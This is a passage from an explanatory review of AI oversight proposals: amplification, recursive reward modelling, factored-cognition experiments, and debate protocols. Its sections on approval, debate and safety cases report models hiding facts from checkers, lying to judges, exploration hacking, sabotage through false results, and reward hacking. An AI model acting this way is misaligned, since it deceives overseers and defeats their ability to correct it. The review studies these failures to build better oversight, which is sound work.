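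The experiment is good evidence that the loop can work when nobody supplies correct answers to the larger questions and when the answers X imitates keep changing. However, to keep training stable, the researchers used an average of recent versions of X in the composite, and increased the puzzle size from 8 to 64 only as X learned to match at least 85% of the composite's answers. The models trained on correct answers also needed to start with smaller puzzles.

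But the researchers chose puzzles they already knew how to split, so their results don't show whether people can split messy questions, or how much small mistakes would build up if they tried. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more examples, because imitating a person who splits questions might require a good language model.

### Imitation, approval and help with evaluation

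In the experiments, X learned to copy the composite's answers. A developer could also use the composite to judge X's answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) treats the two approaches separately. In imitative amplification, H and the copies of X write a transit plan, and X learns to write the same plan. In approval-based amplification, X writes the plan, H scores it after consulting copies of X, and X learns to get high scores.

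Hubinger compares what each approach would produce if training went perfectly, with unlimited data, model capacity and time. Imitation would produce HCH, a tree made up entirely of people, whom developers can choose and instruct. He therefore hopes developers could make the tree safe, though he accepts that the people in it might follow a harmful policy by accident or on purpose.

Perfect approval-based training would instead produce a tree in which people alternate with models, and each model gives whatever answer would win the most approval from the person below it. This tree's behaviour is much harder to predict, because knowing how people behave isn't enough. Suppose H approves of a plan because its passenger forecast is convincing. Training then rewards convincing forecasts, whether or not they are accurate. Hubinger also worries that X would have an incentive to hide facts from a person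 checking it for deception. The commenter who calculated the size of the team likewise considers imitation safe and rewards unsafe.

Approval might produce a more capable model than imitation, because X could suggest a route that no person would have thought of, and H would only have to recognise that it was good. Imitation can't produce such a route if the tree of people would never find it. For example, Hubinger considers the possibility that hard problems require flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce.

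The distinction between imitation and approval is not sharp. Hubinger notes that approval could also lead to HCH if H decided on an answer before seeing X's, and then scored X's answer by how close it was to H's own. Conversely, a person in an imitative tree might ask for a thousand plans and pick the most convincing, which would bring back the problem with approval. The risk seems to depend mainly on whether any part of the system searches for answers that people will approve of.

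A third approach is recursive reward modelling, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes as a form of iterated amplification that replaces imitation with a reward model. A first assistant learns from a person's feedback, as in RLHF. That assistant helps the person evaluate a second model on a harder task, the second helps evaluate a third, and so on.

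One example is a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading a novel for every piece of feedback would take a person far too long. Instead, assistant models summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. The person uses their reports to judge the novel. Each of these tasks is easier than writing the book, so people can train the assistants first.

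This depends on evaluation being easier than doing the task, which isn't always true. Checking a yes-or-no answer can be as hard as giving one, although Leike and colleagues argue that evaluating an explanation is usually easier than writing one. The person's evaluation also has to cover every aspect that matters. For example, if no assistant checks whether a novel's plot makes sense, the training won't discourage incoherent plots. Leike and colleagues suggest that one model could propose how to divide up the evaluation while another looks for gaps, but they leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would grow from one step to the next.

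Approval-based amplification scores each answer separately. Recursive reward modelling can reward a model for how a long series of actions turns out, so the model can learn long-term strategies. Hubinger considers this both an advantage and a danger. If models in the tree have different goals for the final result, they might compete for control over it. As with approval-based amplification, perfect training wouldn't produce a tree made up only of people.

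Leike and colleagues limit their proposal to one model and one user, and explicitly set aside how to combine the preferences of several.

### Who pursues amplification now

The arguments for these approaches date from 2018 to 2020, and most researchers still treat them as proposals. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling among proposed techniques not yet evaluated on realistic tasks. Shi and colleagues listed both as proposed mechanisms in 2026.

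The name now also covers more than the original method. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the term "amplified oversight". The goal is feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of a model's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it. This goal resembles HCH, but in the paper's example, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge, which is closer to debate.

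*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that people struggle to split up complex tasks at scale. It proposes training a strong model to do the splitting instead, so that a human-level AI can judge the pieces. This removes a practical obstacle, but also the part of the original loop in which H's choices define a good answer.

The San Francisco company Deep Cogito trains language models with a method called iterated distillation and amplification. *Cogito v1 Preview* covers models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extends the method to 671 billion parameters and describes it as having a model internalise its own reasoning, so that the model relies less on long searches when it answers. The company reports strong benchmark results for both generations.

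Deep Cogito's amplification step uses extra computation, according to The Digital Insider's *Deep Cogito open LLMs use IDA to outperform same size models*. The company therefore still alternates between producing better answers slowly and training a model to give them quickly. But the better answers seem to come from the model's own extended reasoning, without a person who splits questions and weighs the results. The models' performance may be evidence that distillation works at scale, but it isn't evidence of whether a person can coordinate copies of a model well enough to match a team.

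## Whether hard questions can be split among people who each see a part

Amplification keeps improving a model only as long as a person working with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. For this to hold round after round, hard questions have to divide into pieces that someone with little time and little knowledge of the larger question can handle. Ought calls this way of working factored cognition.

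The multiplication in the previous section can be split perfectly among several people, because whoever works out 3 × 5019 doesn't need to know what the answer is for. It is less clear that the choice of a transit system can be split this way.

### The case for splitting

Christiano and colleagues base their case for splitting up hard questions mainly on a comparison with organisations. They argue that groups of people often do far better than individuals, and that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees because training gives each copy no purpose except to solve the problem it is given. Nobody would have to manage office politics or conflicting preferences.

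They also show how far the transit question can be broken down. Forecasting passenger numbers, for example, splits into measuring how many people travel now, correcting for measurement errors, and extending the trend. A person can even split a question about a document without reading all of it. To find the largest risks in a hundred-page design, someone can look at small parts and ask increasingly narrow questions until each depends on an isolated fact.

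The success of organisations such as transit departments shows that groups can outperform individuals, but not that they can do so when each member sees only a fragment of the question. A transit department's engineers trained for years, read the same reports and talk to one another every day. Christiano and colleagues think realistic tasks can probably be split, but leave a convincing demonstration to future work.

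### What splitting might lose

Some understanding takes years to build. If a thousand people who had never studied physics each spent 15 minutes on the hardest exercise in a physics textbook, they could look up every definition, but someone would still have to know enough of the definitions at once to see which ones matter.

A supporter can reply that the copies in later rounds are not beginners, since they have learned from all the earlier rounds, but this helps only if those rounds produced good answers. The expertise must come from either how the person splits questions or what the model already knows.

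Other ideas may occur only to someone who can see the whole problem. A planner with the full map might notice that two proposed lines pass close to a disused railway tunnel, and that a third route through it would be cheaper than either. Nobody estimating the cost of just one line would find that route. The person at the top could ask someone else whether there is a better route, but that person would need the full map too.

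Workers can also give answers that are each correct alone but wrong when combined. One worker might estimate the cost of a tunnel by assuming that crews will dig at night, while another predicts few noise complaints by assuming that they will dig during the day. Giving workers more context would prevent this, but they would spend more of their time reading, and if each had to read everything, splitting the question would help little.

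These objections are reasons to expect losses from splitting, but they don't show that it must fail. Only experiments can show how large the losses are.

### Solving problems in relay and in trees

Ought ran some of the first experiments, using people without any AI. In one, participants tried to solve puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of problems that require both mathematics and programming. Each person worked for ten minutes, then handed their notes and code to the next. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts on 40 problems, spending about 47 hours in total, and solved four of the problems.

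That is a poor result, but 15 of the problems received fewer than five attempts, or at most 40 minutes of work each. Participants also varied widely in skill, and some couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, so Ought found it hard to tell whether splitting had caused the failures. Newcomers couldn't be sure that the code strangers had left them was free of bugs. People also needed several turns to learn that preparing the problem for the next person helped more than rushing ahead. Ought concluded that it had mostly learned how to run such experiments, and had not yet learned anything substantial about which strategies were most promising.

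Amplification uses a tree rather than a chain like the relay's. Ought tested trees in seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 participants each. In six of them, the groups answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test. Participants usually had 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when split, so the groups finished only a few.

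Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It expected participants to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, but suspected that the sessions hadn't reached the hardest part of the problem.

The slowness is a weak objection to amplification, because the finished model learns to answer without going through the tree. But one person could find the answers to these questions in ten minutes, so they were too easy to test the main claim, that a group can do what no member could do alone.

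### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) later tested whether people could judge an argument if each of them saw only one step. The experiment worked as follows:

1. An expert read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. One example was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations.
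2. The expert built a case for the claim, even if it was false, from quotations and sometimes from smaller claims that had quotations of their own.
3. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step.
4. Participants who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely its conclusion was to be true, given the evidence.
5. If the participants' combined estimate for any step was too low, the whole claim counted as false.

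The arguments had one to five steps. Ought analysed 49 of them, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgements. People who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. With the longer arguments, the group accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true. But it rejected the other 14 true claims, so its overall accuracy was 69%.

Even this result depended on how Ought chose, after seeing the data, to combine the judges' estimates for each step. Ought reached 69% accuracy by relying almost entirely on the most sceptical judge and failing a step if that judge's estimate was below 23%. When it used the median judge and a cut-off of 75%, accuracy fell to 55%.

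The choice mattered so much because participants disagreed widely about whether the same evidence made a claim likely or unlikely. They were also too trusting, and on average rated most of the false claims as more likely true than false.

Some mistakes seem to result directly from showing people only part of a review. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations supporting this claim called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which suggests teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the remarks that made this clear were scattered through the review, so no short quotation could correct the impression. In another review, a paragraph as a whole praised the film, although hardly any sentence in it did so on its own. Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases better but had not tested them.

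The experiment was easier than amplification would be in one respect, because the experts who built the arguments had read the whole review. In amplification, the person at the top of a tree may have to choose subquestions before anyone understands the whole. The experiment was harder in other respects, because the participants had little practice and the trees were tiny. Ought could not tell whether the longer arguments worked better than those with a single step. The results therefore don't rule out that large, experienced groups could split hard questions, but they give little reason to think so, since anyone can read a film review in a few minutes.

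### How errors build up

Larger trees give workers more chances to make mistakes. The tree in the previous section had 781 people. Suppose each of them does their step correctly 99% of the time, their errors are independent, and the final answer is right only if every step is. The chance of a correct answer is then

0.99^781 ≈ 0.0004, or 0.04%.

An obvious remedy is to give each step to three people and take the majority answer. A step then succeeds if all three are right or exactly two are:

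0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997.

The chance that all 781 steps succeed rises to 0.9997^781, or about 79%. This takes 2,343 people. At 15 minutes each, they would spend a total of about 586 hours on one question.

The improvement depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose each person is still wrong on 1% of steps, but some of those steps mislead all three people. The table shows how quickly the benefit disappears.

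| Share of each person's errors that all three make together | Chance that all 781 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| One in ten | 38% |
| Half | 2% |
| All | 0.04% |

Someone also has to take the vote. Engineers have studied this problem in circuits built from unreliable parts, where one component reports the majority of three copies of a computation. If each copy is wrong with probability a, and the component that takes the vote errs with probability e, Evans and Schulman (2003) give the probability of a wrong result as

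(1 − e) × (a³ + 3a²(1 − a)) + e × ((1 − a)³ + 3a(1 − a)²).

If three people vote on a piece of the question, each independently wrong 1% of the time, and the step that combines their answers is also wrong 1% of the time, the result is wrong 1.03% of the time. That is slightly worse than asking one person. A computer can count identical answers without error, but three people who assess the same transit route will write three different paragraphs, and whoever decides which paragraphs agree can make mistakes. Voting on each piece can also produce a combined answer that most of the group would reject.

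The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that every step is essential. If one helper misjudges how many students will use a station, the better design may still win. People can also notice when answers don't fit together. In the puzzle experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the algorithm returned a question mark when the answers it received were inconsistent or inconclusive. At each harder level, the algorithm and model together were slightly less accurate than the model alone had been on the level below, but the losses were small enough for training to succeed. Those puzzles had clear rules, though, and nobody has shown that people would catch as many contradictions in a transit plan. Checking at lower levels also can't make up for an important question that the person at the top forgot to ask.

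Paul Christiano calls a related problem, in which a worker stops trying to help, "reliability amplification". *Universality and security amplification* describes it as combining several agents that are probably cooperative into a group that cooperates more reliably. In his example, he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn one day in a million, and the aim is to form a group of his copies that would want this only one day in a billion. He thinks this is probably possible because, if each agent is sufficiently likely to cooperate, a large group will very rarely contain more than one uncooperative agent.

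Three copies of the same person could be hardly safer as a group than a single copy, because a question that provokes one could easily provoke the others. If the copies failed independently, each on one day in a million, at least two would fail together on only about three days in a trillion.

### Models that learn to delegate

Experiments with models can use far larger trees than Ought could. In an early example, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of the language model GPT-3 to summarise short passages of a book, then to summarise those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People trained the model by writing and comparing summaries of the small pieces, so they didn't have to read entire novels.

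The resulting summaries were usually sensible, and about 5% were as good as summaries written by people. But many read like lists of events, as one might expect if the meaning of a book is spread across it. A fixed procedure divided the text, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone could find a good way to split a harder question.

More recent work trains the model to do the splitting. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, gave language models a command that starts another copy of the same model on a subtask. The copy can start further copies of its own. Each one receives

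reward = its own success + λ × the share of its direct helpers that succeeded,

where λ sets how much successful delegation is worth. The researchers used a λ of zero when a model already delegated enough. They also tried rewarding the number of successful helpers rather than the share. The model then learned to start many copies on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and eventually its success rate on the real tasks fell.

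With the better reward, delegation worked well. One test was a crafting game in which making an item may first require making its parts. The researchers trained models on tasks of medium difficulty, then tested them on harder ones. The delegating model succeeded on 88% of the hard tasks, while a model trained to work alone succeeded on 20%, even though it could read the whole task at once. On 50 questions that required searching the web, delegation raised the success rate from 24% to 40%, but the delegating model took about 18 times as long on the questions both models solved.

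These results are much stronger evidence than Ought's experiments that splitting can help. But Gandhi and colleagues point out that their subtasks mostly resembled smaller versions of the original task. In a transit plan, by contrast, one helper might have to estimate construction costs while another decides what the city owes to people who work at night.

Delegating a problem doesn't always mean splitting it. In *HERMES*, Li, Goswami and colleagues (2026) let a small model ask helpers to take one part of a problem, attempt the whole problem independently, or check existing work. Before training, delegation lowered the model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 37% to 16%. The researchers trained it on successful examples from stronger models and then rewarded it for correct final answers, which raised its accuracy with helpers to 47%. Its accuracy without them stayed at about 36%.

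During this training, the model began splitting the competition problems much less often. It still split artificial problems that the researchers had designed to be split, such as two unrelated questions joined into one. At least on the competition problems, much of the benefit probably came from repeated attempts and checking, which don't require a problem to be divisible.

*Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a simpler approach, in which a small model learned to delegate by imitating selected transcripts from a much larger one. It reports substantial gains from what it calls a small-scale exercise. The rationale was that the tasks at the bottom of a tree are ordinary requests, so the main difficulty is learning to coordinate the work from the top, which a person does in amplification.

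### Who decides what counts as success

In the crafting game, a program checked whether each copy had made its item. For the web questions, the dataset supplied the correct final answers, and another AI model, GPT-5-mini, judged the subtasks. Li and colleagues rewarded only correct final answers. People wrote the problems and chose the tests, but the reward was not based on their judgements of the model's work.

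*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to amplification because it deals with subtasks that have no answer key. The model writes a weighted list of criteria for success before it delegates a subtask, and another run of the same model later scores the helper's work against the list.

A model that both writes the criteria and does the work could learn to raise its scores without improving. To prevent this, the researchers had the model attempt the same subtask several times, used a program or an outside judge to check which attempts succeeded, and rewarded criteria that ranked the successes above the failures. The resulting model outperformed other delegating models on two benchmarks, by an average of 5 percentage points on one and 13 on the other.

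The method still needs an outside check on whether the model has succeeded. A program can do this for some tasks, but no program can supply the value judgements that a model trained by amplification is meant to learn from a person. The work on trained delegation shows that models can learn to coordinate copies of themselves when success can be checked. It does not test whether a person's judgement would be preserved through many layers of copies.

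In one part of the study by Shi and colleagues, the AI model Gemini divided questions into subtasks and answered those on which it was confident. Human raters could edit those answers and fill in the rest. Three-person committees were 64.5% accurate with this help and 62.5% accurate without it. But on the questions that Gemini got wrong by itself, they were 21.8% accurate with help and 36.2% accurate without it. They also recognised fewer unsafe plans by AI agents with help (84.9%) than without it (89.7%).

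The comparison was observational, as it was for the other form of help in the study. It is also a weak test of splitting work between people and a model, because the people often did little of it. On one set of factual questions, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks before a rater saw them.

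## How debate turns verdicts on arguments into training

In amplification, a person has to think of the right subquestions, and there is no check for important ones they forget. In debate, a second model searches for weak points and gains by finding them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a training game in which two models argue in front of a human judge and learn from the verdict.

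### The rules of the game

The two players, Alice and Bob, can be copies of the same model. A round goes like this:

1. Both players see a question.
2. Each gives an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which player said the most true and useful things.
5. One player wins and the other loses by the same amount, so they gain nothing by cooperating.

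Reinforcement learning then makes the winner's choices more likely. After training, the developer can stop at the second step and use the model's answer.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of an assistant that helps someone choose a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. This seems decisive until Bob replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. Alice can't think of an answer, so Bob wins.

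A judge who had stopped the game after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska. Irving and colleagues therefore want the game to continue until one player no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. They also want players to stick to their first answers. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii, she should have lost, even if Hawaii was the best choice, because Bali had already beaten Alaska. Over many games, this rule teaches her to start with her best answer.

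### Why one debate can stand for many

The players never discussed jet lag or the price of the flights. Alice could also have argued that Bali is too hot. Bob would have replied that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. Alice would then have said that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob would have pointed out that it is January. If Alice is good at predicting how debates will go, she raised the passport because it was her best chance of winning, so her defeat is evidence that she would have lost with any other argument too.

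Irving and colleagues compare judging a debate to watching two professionals play Go. An amateur can't tell which moves are good but can see who won, and the winner is probably the better player. Debate can also greatly reduce how much the judge has to read. If the debaters have five plausible statements to choose from at each of six turns, the judge reads only one of 5^6 = 15,625 possible debates.

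The method is easiest to check on a question such as how many prime numbers are below 1,000. The answer is 168, but suppose Alice claims 169. Bob asks her how many there are in each half of the range. The true counts are 95 and 73, so if her two numbers add up to 169, at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice splits that half again, and after about ten splits they are arguing over whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and check that number. For a range of a trillion numbers, forty splits would be enough.

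Irving and colleagues generalise this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. They replace the judge with a fast program, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The table shows what such a judge could settle with different amounts of help.

| Help the judge gets | What the judge can settle | Complexity class |
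|---|---|---|
| None | Problems it can solve quickly | P |
| Alice proposes a solution | Problems whose solutions it can check quickly | NP |
| Alice proposes a solution and Bob replies once | Whether some proposal survives every possible reply | Σ₂P |
| Alice and Bob take many turns | Problems that need only a moderate amount of memory, however long they take | PSPACE |

Ordinary RLHF resembles the second row, because people only have to recognise good work. Debate resembles the last row, which includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

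The analogy assumes that both players always make the best possible statement, however much computation that takes, and that the judge checks the last step without mistakes. Irving and colleagues argue that a judge's limited ability need not limit what a model can learn, but they don't expect real models to solve everything in the last row.

They also tried the game on images of handwritten digits, with an image classifier as the judge. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits from six randomly chosen pixels. In the debate, one player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its digit in advance, and 74.4% if it didn't. The players chose pixels by searching ahead with full access to the judge, so the experiment tested the game but not whether models would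 learn to play it well.

### The group behind a verdict

The basic game has a single judge, though a panel could take that role. Debate relies on a group in two other ways, the first of which is in producing the reward. People don't have time to judge every debate, so Irving and colleagues propose training a reward model on human verdicts to judge most of them. Many people would each judge a few debates, and the reward model would combine their verdicts into one standard for judging the rest.

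The other group is imaginary. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which the players pursue every possible argument and counterargument and a judge rules on every branch. This would take too much work to carry out. If a judge spent ten minutes on each of the 15,625 debates in the example above, settling one question would take about 2,600 hours. Debate is meant to give the same answer with a fraction of the work. Like HCH, the full process is an ideal deliberation that training can only approximate.

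### Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep inventing claims that fit everything the judge can check, while an honest opponent needs to expose only one that doesn't.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two people look at a photograph that the judge can't see. Alice truthfully says it shows a cat, whose green eye is inside a small rectangle she has drawn. Bob, arguing that it shows a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. As Bob invents more details, the dispute narrows until Alice can expose him by revealing a single pixel.

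The honest player usually won when the researchers played this game informally. But *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that a judge could ruin the experiment by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. People find it hard to lie that quickly, though a model might not.

The same paper describes an informal debate between experts on theoretical computer science in which a layperson chose the liar as the winner. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never noticed. In a second debate, a judge could ask questions throughout, which fixed the problem. So the claim about lying depends on the judge as well as the debaters. Irving and Askell suspect that debate corrects the mistakes of judges above some threshold of ability and worsens the mistakes of judges below it. They don't know which side of the threshold people are on.

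Honesty may also be unstable during training. Irving and colleagues worry that once both players have become honest, they could lose the ability to expose lies, and one of them could then start winning by lying again.

### Flaws that neither player can find

Bob could win the argument about prime numbers because he knew which half of Alice's count was wrong. But in 2020, Beth Barnes described the problem of "obfuscated arguments", in which both players know that there is a flaw somewhere, but finding it would take more computation than either can manage.

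Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain Barnes's example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong, because a quick test shows that the number isn't prime. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them, so Bob can't tell which range contains one. If he picks the wrong range, Alice is defending a true claim and wins.

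Something similar could happen with a transit plan. Suppose Alice combines a thousand assumptions to predict that a tunnel will cost half as much as any similar tunnel ever has. Bob can be confident that she has made a mistake without being able to find it. If the judge sides with Alice whenever Bob can't point to a flaw, she can win with bad arguments. But if the judge sides with Bob anyway, he can also defeat good arguments by claiming they contain a mistake he can't find.

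Such arguments arose without prompting in earlier experiments. The problem also exposes a weakness in the 2018 analogy, which gave both players unlimited computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which an honest player needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest player who uses far more. But the players have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, which loses much of the benefit of following a single branch.

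### Putting a probability on each step

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates how likely each answer is to be correct.
2. Alice breaks her answer into subclaims that would together establish it.
3. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
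4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

In the last round, Alice's reward is

s × (v − p),

where p is Bob's probability, v is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 if not, and s is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob's reward is the same amount with the opposite sign. In earlier rounds, v comes from Bob's own estimates for the next set of subclaims, so Alice can also gain by catching him in a contradiction.

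Suppose Alice makes an argument with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. If Alice says that 90% is too low for one of them and the judge can check it, she gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average reward is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying "too high" also gives her an average reward of 0. Bob is sure that one of the subclaims is false, so he can still maintain that her conclusion is false, and the obfuscated argument no longer wins.

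At the start, Alice also receives a reward if her answer matches one drawn at random according to Bob's first estimate. If Bob's estimates are good, this reward favours correct answers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward low without using much more computation than she does. An honest Alice can win against any Bob, but only under two conditions. The model has to be able to answer every subclaim that comes up, and the argument has to be stable. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, then stability requires that

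chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε,

where a small ρ means a robust argument. For example, suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to undo the majority, and this gives a ρ of 4. If an argument instead has ten steps that all have to be right, ρ is 10, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 10% chance that the conclusion fails.

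Alice loses when she can find only fragile arguments for a true answer, so the protocol is meant to be safe but not useful in such cases. This could exclude many questions, since a plan or a proof can depend on every step.

The guarantee may also be hard to use in practice. An honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d + 1), where d is the depth of the debate. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, that is 1/256, while the last round alone can change her score by up to 1. Training might need very many debates to detect such a small advantage. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

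The researchers revised the paper in July 2026 to correct an error in its main theorem, which resulted from their earlier definition of stability.

### What a developer would have to show

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, worked out what else would have to be true for debate to make a system safe. They sketched a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In their example, an AI agent does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

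1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. A model that plays this well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low after deployment, because debate training continues.
4. The remaining errors can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim could fail because of "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning of it. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas for detecting this, but they don't yet know how to rule it out.

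The second claim requires good judges as well as a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to cancel out during training, but not their systematic ones. Systematic mistakes also limited Condorcet's juries, but in debate the models are training to win verdicts and may learn to steer debates towards points that judges tend to get wrong. A reward model that stands in for the judges would also have to predict their verdicts accurately.

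Even careful judges can miss an error if they see only the last step of each branch. Alice might give a term one meaning in one subclaim and another meaning elsewhere, so that each subclaim is true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Some versions of debate let Bob cross-examine her to expose this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. They suggest testing judges with trial debates on questions that have known answers, such as mathematics problems, but people who judge these debates well may do worse on questions whose answers nobody can check.

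They also exclude questions that involve value judgements. Their case could cover an agent that decides how to run an experiment, but not one that decides whether a city should spend more on night buses. Even with these restrictions, they don't think a developer could currently make a strong case. They hope better techniques will change that.

### What one judge gains from a debate

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single player argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. Michael and colleagues introduced this comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and human judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Zhang, Foster and Sedoc attribute many of the judges' errors under consultancy to the consultant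 obscuring the relevant evidence.

Hidden information probably explains much of the difference. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues (2024) both found that debate helped, and both asked questions about a passage that the players could read and the judge couldn't. In that setup, an opponent can quote the sentence that a consultant would leave out. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem.

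Debate helped judges find evidence, but it was less clear that it helped them assess reasoning they could already see. Assigning the consultant the wrong answer also made consultancy look worse than it would have with a model that argued for the answer it considered correct.

### Better labels for a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages. In their version, a "proposer" writes a solution and a "critic" decides whether to agree with it. Each then argues for its own view, and a weaker model that can see the whole problem judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer writes and defends the solution without a critic.

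They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which a program could mark. They measured the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

| Task | Debating model | Judge | Change with debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
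| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The three large gains were statistically significant and the two small changes were not. The first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. For the three pairs that benefited, debate lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making the judge reject many more correct ones. This would matter in training, because a model that earns rewards for wrong solutions learns to produce more of them.

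In the three pairs that benefited from debate, Elasky and colleagues found that the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Because they had only five pairs, the researchers treat it as a hypothesis that these differences explain when debate helps.

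Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and removing the later replies made no measurable difference. This fits poorly with the original theory, in which debate gets its power from long exchanges. Elasky and colleagues measured whether debate produces more accurate labels, but they did not train a model on them, so they could not tell whether it would improve or learn to exploit flaws in the labels.

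### Training against a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did train the players. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, works like RLHF but with an AI judge. Its main weakness is reward hacking, where a model learns to get high rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing good work.

A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to play both roles. As Alice, it solved difficult mathematics problems, and as Bob, it criticised the solutions. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed the same throughout and gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six verdicts favoured Alice, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

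The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress in the debate training. For comparison, they also trained Alice with the same judge but no critic, and separately with rewards based on the correct answers.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

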